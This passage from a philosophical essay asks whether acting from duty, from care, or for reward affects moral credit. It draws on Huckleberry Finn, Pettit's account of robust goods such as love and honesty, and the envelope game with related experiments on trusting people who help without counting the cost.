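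Isserow replies that few people's helpful desires are so indiscriminate. Someone who would gladly help a friend set up a computer wouldn't help her set off a nuclear bomb. So the worry has to be that sympathy doesn't guarantee acting rightly, rather than that sympathetic people are likely to act wrongly.

Arpaly and Julia Markovits defend the other theory, that an act has moral worth if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. Returning the wallet is right because the owner is worried and the money is hers. A villager who acts for those reasons earns credit whether or not she thinks about duty. Arpaly and Markovits add that she must care about the owner for the owner's sake, so it isn't enough to hurry because she expects a worried owner to tip well.

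Neither theory gives the reward-led villagers any credit. They disagree about which of the committed villagers deserve it.

### Huckleberry Finn

The main test case is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he thinks it wrong. In Arpaly's retelling, Huck looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none and resolves to do "the right thing". When the chance comes, he can't go through with it, and he concludes that he is weak-willed and might as well stay a bad boy.

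Whether Huck deserves credit depends on why he couldn't betray Jim. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought that Huck was merely soft-hearted and couldn't bear to see a man in chains. Arpaly thinks Huck has been noticing throughout their time on the raft how much he and Jim have in common, including their language, superstitions and much of their ignorance. At one point he surprises himself by apologising to Jim. He has come to see Jim as a person without ever drawing the conclusion, and this is largely why he is so reluctant to betray him. The fact that Jim is a person is also what makes it right to help him.

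If Arpaly's reading is correct, the theory that credit requires acting from duty implies that Huck earns no moral worth by helping Jim, because he acts against what he takes to be his duty. Kantians can still say that he has an amiable temperament, but that seems too little praise for a boy who gives up his good opinion of himself for a friend.

Wanting to do right isn't enough for credit, either. Arpaly imagines an extremist who believes that killing is wrong only when the victim belongs to his own people. He badly wants to kill a woman who is one of them, but refrains because he wants to do the right thing. He deserves no praise, since her ethnicity has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong. Sliwa's version of the duty theory avoids crediting him because it requires the agent to know that the act is right, and presumably his reasoning is too bad to give him that knowledge. But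 this version still gives no credit to Huck, who doesn't even believe that he is doing right.

The theory of right-making features handles both cases better. Rhys Borchert and Aliya Dewey (2023) argue that theories of this kind also make some acts by animals praiseworthy. If Huck can respond to Jim's humanity without any thought of right and wrong, perhaps a dog can respond to a child's distress. Borchert and Dewey warn that excluding animals risks excluding people like Huck as well.

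Strictly speaking, Huck doesn't hold the value he acts on. If he still deserves credit, a person can earn credit by caring, even without believing the act is good.

### Is the motive of duty a fetish?

Some critics think it is a defect to want to do what is right simply because it is right. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that good people care directly about honesty, fairness and the people they love. In his view, someone makes a fetish of morality if their basic concern is to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be, and they care about other people only because it is right to do so. If the finder told the owner, "Your troubles are of no interest to me, but returning property is obligatory," the owner might well find it chilling.

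The concern to be moral can also be self-absorbed. Arpaly discusses Flaubert's Madame Bovary, who, after the traumatic end of an affair, sews clothes for the poor and sends wood to women in childbirth. She wants to be moral, but mostly she is in love with the romance of it, and she loses interest in orphans when she has a new lover.

Defenders of duty can reasonably reply that a person can care about the owner and also want to do right, and that the second concern may stay in the background until it is needed. Suppose a villager finds a wallet and has some reason to think that the owner stole the money in it. She feels sorry for both the owner and the person he may have robbed. Sympathy alone doesn't tell her what she ought to do, and there is nothing fetishistic about her wanting to know.

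The critics must also describe their own ideal carefully. A villager whose deepest wish was to perform acts that relieve someone's worry would be just as peculiar as one who cared only about rightness. She should want the owner to stop worrying. The features that make an act right show what is worth caring about, but a good person needn't make it her aim to perform acts that have them.

*One Desire Too Many* looks for a position that keeps the best insights of both sides, and several other philosophers also decline to choose between them. Isserow thinks that either motive can earn credit, since neither someone who cares about rightness nor someone who cares about what makes an act right is missing the moral point. In *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, Tal and Tierney (2023) reach a similar conclusion about wrong acts, arguing that more than one kind of motive makes them worse. Zoë Johnson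 King, interviewed for the American Philosophical Association blog's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2025), calls the opposition between the traditions of Hume and Kant "exaggerated and a bit silly". Johnson King's book *Praiseworthiness* gives people credit both for what they care about and for what they try to do about it. It calls this the Partial Credit Approach, because people don't have to be perfect to deserve praise.

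This seems right. It covers nearly everyone in the committed village, including the woman who cares above all about honesty, but not anyone who returns wallets only for the tip.

### Doing right by accident

Both theories are based on the idea that nobody earns credit for doing right by accident. Isserow's simplest example is a person who happens to be standing under a balcony and breaks someone's fall. A less obvious one is a man who deliberately saves you because you owe him money. Since his aim is to be repaid, it is luck that he did what was right.

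Isserow argues that this condition conflicts with another popular idea, that credit doesn't depend on what a person would have done in other circumstances. For example, a dog lover who risks her life to save a group of strangers still deserves praise, even if she would have saved her dog instead had it been in danger. But the complaint against Jean was that in other circumstances she might have killed somebody to spare her friend's feelings.

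The motive of duty has the same difficulty. A person who wants to do right might be wrong about what that is, and might help the art thief out of a sense of duty. Sliwa tries to exclude such people by requiring that a person know her act is right, because someone who knows this couldn't easily have been mistaken about it. But then a person's credit depends on what she would have believed if things had been slightly different.

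Isserow also thinks it is too demanding to give people credit only if they know they are doing right. John sees a child drowning and isn't sure whether he ought to save her, because he may have duties to himself that count against it. He is, with good reason, slightly more confident that he ought to save her than that he ought not to, so he jumps in and gets her out. John didn't know that he was doing right, but it would be harsh to refuse him credit.

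Isserow resolves the conflict by treating what a person would have done in other circumstances as evidence of their motive. Suppose a woman dives into dangerous rapids to rescue her poodle. Her credit doesn't depend on whether she would have done it for a heavier dog, such as a Great Dane. If she wouldn't have done it without an audience, that does seem to matter, but only because it reveals that she wanted applause, and she loses the credit because of that motive. The easy escape in Batson's experiments provided the same kind of evidence.

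A good motive still isn't quite enough on Isserow's account. Cara wants to do her duty but has no idea whether she ought to give to famine relief, so she flips a coin to decide. If she ends up giving, she does the right thing by luck. The agent must also act competently, which for Isserow means having a justified belief that she ought to do what she does. That doesn't require expertise, and the justification may come from compassion as well as reflection.

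Other philosophers give more weight to what the agent would have done in different circumstances. Fearnley (2022), in *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, argues that we can't properly judge how much credit someone deserves by looking only at whether she acted for the right reasons. Arpaly thinks that credit increases with the depth of a person's concern. Suppose one donor would keep giving through a severe depression, another gives as long as nothing serious is troubling her, and a third gives because a charity called when her credit card was within reach. All three may act for moral reasons, but the first deserves the most praise.

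Isserow would presumably say that the first donor has more virtue, which depends on her whole character, rather than that this gift has more worth. But the depth of a donor's concern is also a fact about her when she gives, and the first donor's steadiness is evidence of it. So Arpaly can agree with Isserow that other circumstances matter as evidence and still give the first donor more credit for this gift.

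### A reward that never fails

Kant valued a good will for itself, but he also objected that other motives lead to right acts only now and then, and often to wrong ones. That objection fails in a village where owners always pay and neighbours always find out, because there the desire for a reward leads to the right act every time.

Arpaly considers a world like this, in which an invisible hand makes the profit motive reliably produce right actions, and thinks the shopkeeper would still be doing right by accident. He would be like someone who reads Nabokov's *Lolita* for the scandal and not because it is a very good book. Even if every scandalous novel were a masterpiece, reading them for the scandal wouldn't show good taste.

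"Accident" is a slightly misleading word for this, though. Suppose the village council set up the payments because it wants owners to get their wallets back. Then it is no coincidence that the rewarded act is also the right one. But the council arranged that, and a finder who would do whatever it paid for has only carried out the act. He has no interest of his own in what makes the act right, and a more reliable reward wouldn't give him one.

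The villagers could therefore deserve different credit even if they would never act differently. Suppose a man returns wallets for the money, but would return them out of concern for the owners if there were no reward. That concern reflects well on his character, but if credit for an act depends on the motive behind it, he earns none when he returns a wallet for the money.

### Caring about the owner and wanting the tip

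*Do Your Duty*, a University of Notre Dame teaching page, interprets Kant as giving credit for an act with mixed motives in proportion to how much duty motivates it. On this reading, a person who volunteers with a children's charity mainly out of duty, and partly because the children make her laugh, acts very admirably. She acts only somewhat admirably if the laughter is her main motive.

A person may also have two motives but act on only one. Chan, in *Acting Solely from Good Motives and the Problem of Indifference*, attributes this view to Herman and to the philosopher W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross wrote that a man who feels both ambition and a sense of duty may act wholly from either. On this view, a finder who would also enjoy the reward but acts wholly for the owner's sake gets full credit.

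Ross also thought that good motives add up. He illustrated this by giving an act from duty alone a value of 10, an act from love alone 8, and an act from both 18, provided that each motive would have been sufficient by itself. Nobody can measure these values, but if Ross is right, a villager who cares about the owner and also wants to be honest might deserve more credit than someone with only one of these motives. A wish for a tip would presumably add nothing, but it wouldn't subtract anything either unless there was something bad about it.

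The harder case is a finder who needs both motives to act. It is raining, the owner lives three miles away, and neither concern for him nor the tip alone would have got her out of the house. She deserves some credit, because his worry was part of why she went, but less than a neighbour who would have gone without the tip, since the neighbour's concern is evidently stronger.

The reward-led villagers have no such concern, and Chan gives a reason to judge them more harshly than most philosophers have. On the traditional theories, lacking a good motive can leave an act without worth but can't make it bad. Chan describes a parent who buys a son and a daughter equally enjoyable Christmas presents, the son's out of love and the daughter's only so that she won't have a tantrum and bother her brother. It is right to give her a present, yet the parent seems to act badly in giving it for that reason.

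Chan concludes that we should look at the motives a person lacks as well as the ones she acts on. Her act is worse the more her concerns are out of proportion to what matters. By that measure, a villager who sees a distressed owner purely as a source of money may be doing something slightly bad, even though it is the right thing to do.

This is less convincing for the villager than for the parent. A daughter can expect her parent to love her, but someone who drops a wallet can't expect much from whoever picks it up. Few customers would think Kant's shopkeeper treats them badly by charging a fair price. Indifference seems to count against a finder mainly when the owner's need is hard to ignore, for example when they open the door in tears.

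### Praise as a tool

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, may doubt that any of this matters. Praising someone is itself an act, so perhaps people should praise whoever it is useful to praise. Consequentialists can judge motives by their results too. McDougal reports Henry Sidgwick's suggestion that the right motive is the one that produces the right act. The reward-led villagers' motive has produced the right act all fifty times, so by that standard it is as good as anyone's. McDougal objects that a motive can have value or disvalue apart from the act it leads to. Someone who tries to get the most out of a holiday may enjoy it less, even if he makes all the best choices.

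Treating praise purely as a tool also has the odd result that praise would do the most good in the village where nobody has earned it. The committed villagers would return wallets without praise, but some of the reward-led villagers return them for a good name and would stop if nobody praised them.

Arpaly answers by separating how much praise a person deserves from whether anyone should praise her. A consequentialist can accept this distinction. She can recommend thanking the reward-led villagers warmly, so that they keep returning wallets, and still think they deserve less credit than their neighbours. She can also believe that giving to charity is right because it makes people happier, and that a donor who wants people to be happier deserves more praise than one who wants a tax deduction.

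The usefulness of praise may even depend on whether the recipients deserve it. Johnson King tells the Blog of the APA that a large body of research in education and psychology suggests that praise works better than blame at keeping students on task. But praise given without regard to merit doesn't motivate or inform people much. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a number of essential workers publicly criticised the applause they were getting, some with what Johnson King calls "brutal frankness".

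A consequentialist could reply that deserving praise just means being the kind of person it is generally useful to praise. But suppose a villager walks ten miles to return a wallet, leaves it on the owner's doorstep at night and dies on the way home. Nobody finds out who brought it, so nobody can praise her, and praise couldn't influence her anyway. She still seems to deserve praise if she returned the wallet for the owner's sake, but not if she planned to come back in the morning for a reward.

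## Do people lose anything when others treat them well only for reward?

A woman whose lost wallet is returned has her money back, whether the person who found it cared about her or hoped for a tip. The finder's motive may affect how much credit he deserves, but it isn't obvious that it makes any difference to her. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question using examples of spouses and friends rather than strangers, because a difference should be easiest to see in close relationships.

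### The deceived businessman

In a thought experiment from Shelly Kagan's *Normative Ethics* (1998), two successful businessmen die believing that they had everything they wanted, including a loving wife, adoring children and the respect of the community. One of them is right, but the other's wife was cheating on him, his children and neighbours were only using him, and his business partner was stealing from the company, which will soon go bankrupt. He never suspected any of it, so the two men's lives felt exactly the same to them. Weijers (2017), in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?*, reports that the vast majority of people think the undeceived man had the better life.

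Hedonists about well-being disagree. They hold, as Silverstein sets out in *In Defense of Happiness*, that a person's welfare depends only on his experiences or mental states. On this view, the two men's lives went equally well for them because they had the same experiences. The deceived man's wife may have wronged him, but she didn't make him worse off. Kagan's *The limits of well-being* (1992) treats this as a dispute about whether a person's well-being can partly consist of facts outside his own mind.

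Nagel (1970), in *Death*, describes a man whose friends treat him politely but betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him. If what he doesn't know can't hurt him, none of this is a misfortune for him. Nagel suggests that people suffer when they discover a betrayal because it was already bad for them. A hedonist can say instead that betrayal is usually bad because people suffer when they discover it. Nagel's explanation seems closer to how people feel. A man who learns at seventy that his friends have always despised him is upset about the past forty years as well as about finding out.

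Perhaps the businessman also lost something because he didn't get what he wanted. Derek Parfit describes the Success Theory in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. On that theory, how well a person's life goes depends on whether he gets what he wants for it. If he strongly wants other people not to deceive him, it is worse for him if they do, even if he never knows. Weijers objects that fulfilling an arbitrary desire often does us no good. If the desire isn't arbitrary, it must rest on something that seems valuable, and we still need to know what that is.

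Weijers also thinks the comparison is unfair to hedonists. Both lives contain the same amount of happiness, so a person loses no happiness by choosing the one with the honest family, and anyone even slightly unsure that only experiences matter should choose it. Similarly, someone who believed that only truth, beauty and friendship matter would be foolish to turn down a life that had just as much of them and was also happy.

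A fairer test would make people give something up. Weijers proposes one about Jenny, an atheist who loves discussing atheism with her husband, Fred. Fred secretly becomes religious but keeps up the conversations for her sake, and his new faith makes him a more attentive husband. Jenny dies without finding out. In another version of her life, Fred takes up an online game instead of religion, so he has nothing to hide, and Jenny is somewhat less happy. I suspect many people would prefer the first life for her. But Fred loves Jenny in both versions, so the example compares happiness with truth and doesn't test the importance of affection, which the businessman most obviously lacked.

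Ordinary opinion gives the hedonist some support. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, by Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, describes experiments in which Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron told participants about a cheerful man and then revealed that his family and friends despised him. Participants' ratings of his life depended mainly on how he felt. The news affected their judgments of whether he was doing well or had a good life more than their judgments of whether he was happy. In their own studies, Bronsteen and colleagues found that happiness, getting what one wants and success all affected how well people thought a life had gone, and happiness had an especially strong effect.

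The businessman also suffers wrongs that have little to do with rewards, since his partner robs him and his wife cheats on him. The reward-led villagers don't rob or lie to anyone, and the owners may know that finders expect a tip. Pogge (2013) makes a closer comparison between living with someone who cares about you and living with someone who behaves the same way for fear of missing out on your mother's fortune. Most people would mind the difference, even if the second person were open about it. A hedonist can fairly ask what they would lose by living with the second person.

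### Thin benefits and robust goods

Philip Pettit's *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) gives one of the most detailed answers. Suppose you ask a mechanic whether your brakes are safe, and he truthfully tells you that they aren't. Pettit calls this true answer a thin benefit, and you have it whatever the mechanic's reason for giving it. But perhaps he told the truth only to sell you new brakes, and would have lied if the old ones had been fine. An honest mechanic would have told you the truth either way, because he has a lasting disposition to do so. When the answer comes from that disposition, you also get his honesty, which Pettit calls a rich or robust good because it requires him to tell you the truth both now and in a range of situations that don't arise.

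Love has the same structure, with care as the thin benefit. A husband who looks after his wife while she is rich, and would leave if she lost her money, gives her care but not love. For respect, the thin benefit is restraint, or leaving someone free to make her own choices. Pettit's example of someone who receives restraint without respect is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. He imagines that her husband, Torvald, happily lets her read, wear and say what she likes. But the law would let Torvald stop her whenever he wanted, so she does these things only with his permission. Pettit therefore thinks that respect requires a good disposition and also, unlike love and honesty, the backing of the law.

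No friend would help in every imaginable situation, so Pettit sets limits. A good friend needn't bring you soup when you are well. She needn't bring it when she has a medical emergency of her own, because that matters more. And she can be your friend today even if she wouldn't bring you soup after the friendship ended. Pettit calls these limits priming, support and modesty. He also excuses people who are unable to help.

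Ferguson (2018), in *On Love's Robustness*, writes the resulting definition of love in terms of sets of possible situations. Let *P* be the situations in which something still calls for care, *S* those in which the reasons for giving it still outweigh the reasons against, and *M* those in which the carer hasn't lost the disposition to care. Then:

*A* gives *B* love if and only if *A* actually cares for *B* and would do so in every situation that is in all three of the sets *P*, *S* and *M*.

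In the two villages, the thin benefit is getting the wallet back. A committed villager who returns it out of concern also gives the owner kindness, and the woman who cares most about honesty also gives the owner honesty. A reward-led villager gives the owner only the wallet. Pettit (2023), in *A Morality Fit for Humans*, says that someone who helps you out of opportunism may do you a lot of good but doesn't give you "the real thing". The same is true of a friend who helps you only out of general benevolence, since a friend's reason for helping has to be that you are his friend.

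Pleasure is different, according to Pettit, because the amount an act produces doesn't essentially depend on the motive. A finder who wants a tip can make an owner just as happy as a finder who cares. So a hedonist would count fifty relieved owners in each village over the year, while Pettit would also count fifty acts of kindness or honesty in one of the villages.

### Security against another person's will

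Pettit's most disputed claim is that we want the people who love us to care for us in very unlikely situations just as much as in likely ones. Dangers such as illness, by contrast, usually worry people less when they are less likely. In Oscar Wilde's *The Importance of Being Earnest*, Jack calls himself Ernest in London, and Gwendolen's attachment to him turns out to depend on the name. Even if he were almost certain to go on being Ernest, something would be wrong with her love.

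His explanation is that illness is a matter of luck, while a lover's or friend's help is up to them. Against bad luck, all we can sensibly want is better odds. When something depends on another person's choice, we also want protection against their whims, weakness or hostility. A loving person provides some of this protection because she doesn't treat a new name or a few extra pounds as a reason to reconsider. (That may also make her a safer person to deal with, but here Pettit is concerned with what she gives.)

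Suppose two friends have each promised to drive you to hospital if you ever need it. Nina will come unless her old car fails to start, which happens one time in twenty. Paul's car always starts, but he helps you only because you lend him your cottage every summer, and there is a one in twenty chance that you will have sold it by the time you need him. Each is therefore 95% likely to come. If you only wanted to reach the hospital, you would have no reason to prefer either.

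But they would let you down in different ways. Nina comes whenever she can, so the probability that she comes, given that she is able to, is 1. For Paul it is 0.95, because in 5% of the cases where he is able to come, he decides not to.

Now suppose the chance that you will have sold the cottage is only one in a thousand. Paul is then 99.9% likely to come, and if you were in labour you should ring him first. On Pettit's account, though, he still isn't giving you friendship, because he would leave you waiting if the arrangement stopped suiting him.

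In a separate paper, Ferguson argues that Pettit has misunderstood why robustness matters. Ferguson thinks we value it because it makes a certain kind of benefit more likely, not because it protects us. Nina can stop being your friend whenever she likes, so her disposition doesn't make you much less vulnerable to her. People don't value love for protection either. Falling in love usually makes them more vulnerable, and they don't always welcome love from someone they don't love back.

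Pettit replies that he was explaining only why people who value love don't discount the unlikely situations, not why love is valuable. He compares love to keeping a promise. It is good to keep a promise once you have made it, but that doesn't show that it was good to make it. Similarly, once you depend on someone's care, it matters a great deal that she doesn't give it only when it suits her, even if you would have been less vulnerable had you never met. Her disposition needn't last forever to be worth having, because it protects you for as long as she acts from it.

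This answers the complaint about vulnerability, but Ferguson can explain the preference for Nina without mentioning security. If we want to make acts of friendship likely, rather than lifts to hospital, then Nina has a 95% chance of providing one and Paul has none. Pettit thinks this is nearly the same as his own view, since people perform more acts of friendship by acting from a friend's disposition more often. The two views largely agree about whom to prefer. But Ferguson's explanation seems simpler, because Paul's reason for coming bothers us, and it would even if we never thought about the cottage being sold.

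Sven Nyholm raises a related worry about romance. People want their partners to love them freely, and it isn't very flattering to learn that a husband is caring because a disposition has overridden his free will. Nyholm also thinks, and Pettit agrees, that love is good in itself and not just as a way of securing care. Pettit adds that someone whose partner acts out of love thereby has secure care, just as someone with the right antibodies is thereby immune, so the love isn't a separate cause of the secure care.

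### Counting kindness as a consequence

Pettit is a consequentialist, but he counts love, honesty and respect among an act's consequences, so he can say that the same fifty returned wallets lead to a better result in one village than in the other. Andrić (2019), in *Consequentialism and Robust Goods*, argues that Pettit's theory fails because it implies very implausible judgements about value.

A theory like this could favor a policy that helps fewer people. Suppose an official can pay either for rewards, which will get a hundred lost wallets returned, or for lessons in kindness, which will get only ninety returned, all by people who care. If kindness counts as an extra good, ninety kind acts might outweigh ten lost wallets, but the ten owners, some of whom have lost their rent money, would probably disagree.

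Pettit could reply that there may be no exact answer, because he doubts that different goods have weights precise enough to rank every pair of options. He could also give kindness between strangers very little weight. Either reply avoids the worst result, but with the first, the official still doesn't know what to do, and the second makes the difference between the villages very small.

Another question is whether a consequentialist can be a friend at all. If Nina drives you to hospital because she has worked out that this is best for the world, she isn't acting out of friendship. Pettit answers that a consequentialist can keep her concern for the wider good on standby, like a doorman who reads a book but will get up if he hears someone coming in. She helps a friend move to a new apartment without considering whether it is right, but starts to consider it if he asks for help moving a body.

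### Gold diggers and bad haircuts

Ferguson's more basic objection is that robust care is neither sufficient nor necessary for love. A gold digger might look after a rich man attentively because she hopes to inherit his money, but stop if he lost his fortune. That should show she doesn't love him, but Pettit's definition excludes situations in which the carer has lost the disposition to care. If the loss of his fortune would destroy her disposition, she still cares for him in every situation the definition counts, so by that definition she gives him love.

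Even more oddly, the same limit gives a man a better claim to love his girlfriend if he is more fickle. Suppose he would stop looking after her if she got a bad haircut. If he would still have the disposition to care but the haircut would keep him from acting on it, he fails the test and doesn't give her love now. If the haircut would destroy the disposition completely, he passes, because that situation no longer counts.

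Pettit says that a gold digger doesn't lose her disposition when her partner's money runs out. She was always disposed to sponge off him, and now he has nothing left to take. That description is fair, but we can give it only if we know her motive. Her motive shows that she doesn't love him, and what she would do if he were poor is just good evidence of that motive. This resembles Isserow's view of moral credit. Pettit comes close to agreeing when he says that someone who gives you love must help you because you are someone he loves.

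Ferguson argues that robust care isn't necessary for love, because people can be in love before they have had a chance to act on it. Pettit can reasonably answer that he is describing what it takes to give someone love, and a person who has done nothing yet hasn't given any. Loving acts that could easily not have happened are harder for him to account for. A villager who returns a wallet because she is worried about its owner has done something kind, even if she would have walked past it in a worse mood.

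Ferguson therefore separates being in love from acting lovingly. An act of care is an act of love if the person does it for the right reasons, such as the other person's happiness. Someone is in love if she would perform such acts in enough of the situations that call for them, and what counts as enough varies with context and culture. On this account, robustness helps to show how devoted a person is, but a particular act is loving because of her reasons. I think this is the better account, and it applies equally well to kindness.

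### If the reward could never fail

Suppose the reward-led villagers could count on their reward completely. Pettit's main complaint about such a motive is that it provides the benefit only while the incentive lasts. If the incentive could ever lapse while an owner still needed her wallet, she would be more secure in the committed village. But if the reward-led villagers would get and want the reward in every possible situation, owners would be equally secure in both.

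It also matters who guarantees the reward. If the village council pays it, an owner needs to worry that the council, rather than the finder, will change its mind. If the reward came about naturally, like a good harvest, the remaining risk would be more like the risk of illness. By Pettit's own reasoning, it would then make sense for her to care only about the size of the risk.

Even with a perfect reward, the finders' reasons would still differ. If a woman's partner would never leave her, but only because of an inheritance that could never run out, she would have care and security but not a partner who loved her. It is hard to believe that she would be getting everything she wanted from a marriage. A hedonist will deny that this makes her worse off if she never notices, and the businessman case doesn't prove him wrong.

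An owner misses out on much less when a stranger returns her wallet only for a reward. Nagel points out that going without a good is a misfortune only if getting it was a realistic enough possibility. A stranger's concern is much less likely than a spouse's love, so the owner in the reward-led village misses only a small kindness she had little reason to expect.

The loss would be greater if everyone in her life were like him. Pogge imagines a world in which people show each other consideration only because of rewards and punishments, and remarks that robots could be programmed to behave well more reliably than people do. In that world, nobody would care how she was, even if she had excellent doctors, helpful neighbours and children who visited every Sunday.

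## Why do people trust those who do good without counting the cost?

People care how someone comes to do the right thing as well as whether he does it, even though the owner of a lost wallet loses little if a stranger returns it only for a reward. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) describes an experiment by Clayton Critcher and colleagues (2013) in which readers thought better of people who returned a lost wallet without hesitating than of people who hesitated first. Similarly, a colleague who agrees at once to read your draft makes a better impression than one who first asks how long it is, even if both read it.

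Hoffman and colleagues think the question puts people off because it suggests the person might refuse on other occasions. Someone who asks how long a draft is and then agrees might have refused a longer one. The researchers devised the envelope game to work out when a person does better by not asking.

### The envelope game

Suppose Rosa minds Ben's market stall on Saturdays. Every week she gets a message about another job she could do that day, which usually pays a little better than the stall and occasionally pays far better. She chooses whether to open the message, and Ben can tell if she did. Then she either minds the stall or goes to the other job, which she can do even without knowing what it pays. Ben sees this choice too, then decides whether to keep the arrangement or end it. If he keeps it, there is another Saturday with probability *w*, since one of them might move away.

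In the terms of the game, Rosa is player 1, the message is the envelope, and opening it is "looking". Minding the stall is cooperating, and going to the other job is defecting. These are the payoffs for a single Saturday, with some made-up numbers:

| | Rosa gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa minds the stall | *a* = 1 | *b* = 1 |
| Rosa leaves for a slightly better job | *c*<sub>l</sub> = 2 | *d* = −5 |
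| Rosa leaves for a much better job | *c*<sub>h</sub> = 10 | *d* = −5 |

The probability *p* that the temptation is low is 0.7, and *w* is 0.8.

On any Saturday, Rosa would earn more by leaving. Hoffman and colleagues also assume that leaving harms Ben so seriously that his average payoff per Saturday would be negative if she came only when the temptation was low. That payoff is *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d*, which here is 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8, so he would be better off without her.

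Rosa has four main strategies. She can cooperate without looking, look and cooperate anyway, look and cooperate only when the temptation is low, or always defect. Ben can end the arrangement if she looks, end it only if she defects, or end it whatever she does. If Rosa follows either of her first two strategies, she is at the stall every Saturday.

### The average temptation and the highest one

A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own. Suppose Rosa comes every week and Ben keeps her on. She gets 1 on the first Saturday, 1 on the second if there is one, and so on, so the relationship is worth

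*a* + *wa* + *w*²*a* + … = *a*/(1 − *w*) = 1/0.2 = 5.

Now suppose Ben will end the arrangement if Rosa looks. Once she has opened the message, she has lost him whatever she does next, so she may as well take the other job, even if it pays only 2. Leaving without looking would lose him too. Either way, she can expect the average temptation and nothing afterwards. Cooperating without looking is therefore an equilibrium if

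*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *pc*<sub>l</sub> + (1 − *p*)*c*<sub>h</sub>.

The right-hand side is 1.4 + 3 = 4.4, which is less than 5, so Rosa does best to leave the message closed.

If Ben lets her look as long as she comes, she can wait for a good week. When the message offers 10, staying is worth only 5 to her, even counting all the Saturdays to come, so she goes. Looking and always cooperating is an equilibrium only if the relationship is worth more to her than the highest temptation, or at least as much:

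*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *c*<sub>h</sub>.

Since 5 is less than 10, it isn't.

It is easy to work out what Rosa would gain from a tolerant Ben. Let *V* be what she can expect if she looks every week and leaves at the first high offer. With probability *p* the offer is low, so she gets *a* and probably another Saturday. Otherwise she gets *c*<sub>h</sub> and the arrangement ends. So *V* = *p*(*a* + *wV*) + (1 − *p*)*c*<sub>h</sub>, which gives

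*V* = (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*<sub>h</sub>)/(1 − *pw*) = 3.7/0.44 ≈ 8.4.

That is much better than the 5 she would get by always coming. Ben can expect −0.8/0.44, or about −1.8, instead of the 5 he would get if Rosa always came.

Ben therefore has a reason to mind if she opens the message, even in a week when she still comes to the stall. He can't rely on her attendance to tell in time whether she is an opportunist, because there is a 24% chance that four Saturdays will pass without a high offer, and until one arrives an opportunist will come every week.

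Whether he should mind depends on the payoffs and on how long the relationship is likely to last. If the best rival job paid 4, Rosa would never find it worth leaving, and Ben could let her read what she liked. If her absence cost him only 2, he would come out slightly ahead even with an opportunist. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of a business partner who might cut you out of a deal. You needn't worry that he is calculating if he would lose more by ending the partnership than he could gain from the deal. With the original payoffs, Ben can trust Rosa not to look if the chance of another Saturday each week is at least 77%, but he can trust her after she looks only if the chance is at least 90%.

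There is also always an equilibrium without any trust. If Ben will end the arrangement anyway, Rosa may as well defect, and if she always defects, he may as well end it.

### Learning not to look

Few people calculate what they stand to gain or lose before agreeing to read a friend's draft. More often, checking how much a friendship demands just feels wrong. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that people could learn or evolve such feelings without understanding why the feelings benefit them.

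They tested this by simulating two populations, one in Rosa's position and one in Ben's, in which more successful strategies became more common. They started from 10,000 random mixtures of strategies for each of 50 values of *a* and ran each for 1,000 generations. The populations settled into patterns that matched the equilibria. Either everyone in Rosa's position defected, or everyone in her position cooperated without looking, which lasted only if enough of their partners left when they saw someone look.

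With Rosa's payoffs, "enough" means more than about 72% of partners. If a share *q* of partners leave when she looks and the rest leave only when she defects, an opportunist can expect 3.7*q* + 8.4(1 − *q*), which is less than 5 only when *q* is above that level. People can therefore become more calculating simply because their neighbours have stopped minding it.

Hoffman and colleagues argue that Ben does better by paying attention to whether Rosa looks if there is even a small chance that she will. If she never looked, he would gain nothing from being ready to leave when she did.

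### Paying to help a stranger

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments on cooperating without counting the cost. In one, people could choose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them before they decided. In the other, the researchers timed how long people considered the cost. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. People who cooperated this way earned more trust than calculating cooperators, and were also more trustworthy.

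Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, repeated the first experiment with 1,306 pairs of people in the UK. One person in each pair, the potential helper, had 10 pence and could spend some of it to give 15 pence to someone whose partner had cheated them. The researchers had made up both the victim and the cheat. Helping always cost 5 pence, but the potential helper knew only that it could cost anything from nothing to 10 pence, and could check the exact cost before deciding. The other person, the observer, then chose how much of another 10 pence to entrust to the potential helper. The researchers tripled this amount, and the potential helper decided what share to give back.

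When observers couldn't see whether anyone had checked, 78% of people checked. When observers could see, 69% did. The amounts that people entrusted and gave back were as follows:

| | Share of the 10p that observers entrusted | Share that the person gave back |
|---|---|---|
| Helped without checking | 63% | 49% |
| Helped after checking | 61% | 44% |
| Refused after checking | 30% | 21% |
| Refused without checking | 29% | 16% |

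Because entrusted money was tripled, helpers who hadn't checked returned about 1.5 pence on average for each penny entrusted to them, and helpers who had checked returned about 1.3. Not checking was therefore a real sign of trustworthiness, but observers barely acted on it. They entrusted only about three points more to helpers who hadn't checked, a gap that could easily be chance by the standard test, though a Bayesian analysis favoured a real difference. Among participants who understood the rules well, the gap was nearly six points. Whether someone had helped at all made a much larger difference, of over 30 points.

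Engeler and Raihani found different results for punishment in another experiment, where people could pay to take money from the cheat instead of helping the victim. People again checked the price less often when observers could see, 54% of the time rather than 67%. But observers didn't trust punishers more for not checking, and may have trusted them slightly less. Observers may have had doubts about anyone so ready to punish.

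In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) failed to replicate a finding from Jordan and colleagues, although they used 1,826 people and the original study used 735. They retested only one finding from each of 26 papers, so Jordan and colleagues' other findings may still be right, and Engeler and Raihani's results support some of them. But the effects are evidently small, and it would be a mistake to read much into one colleague's question about page numbers.

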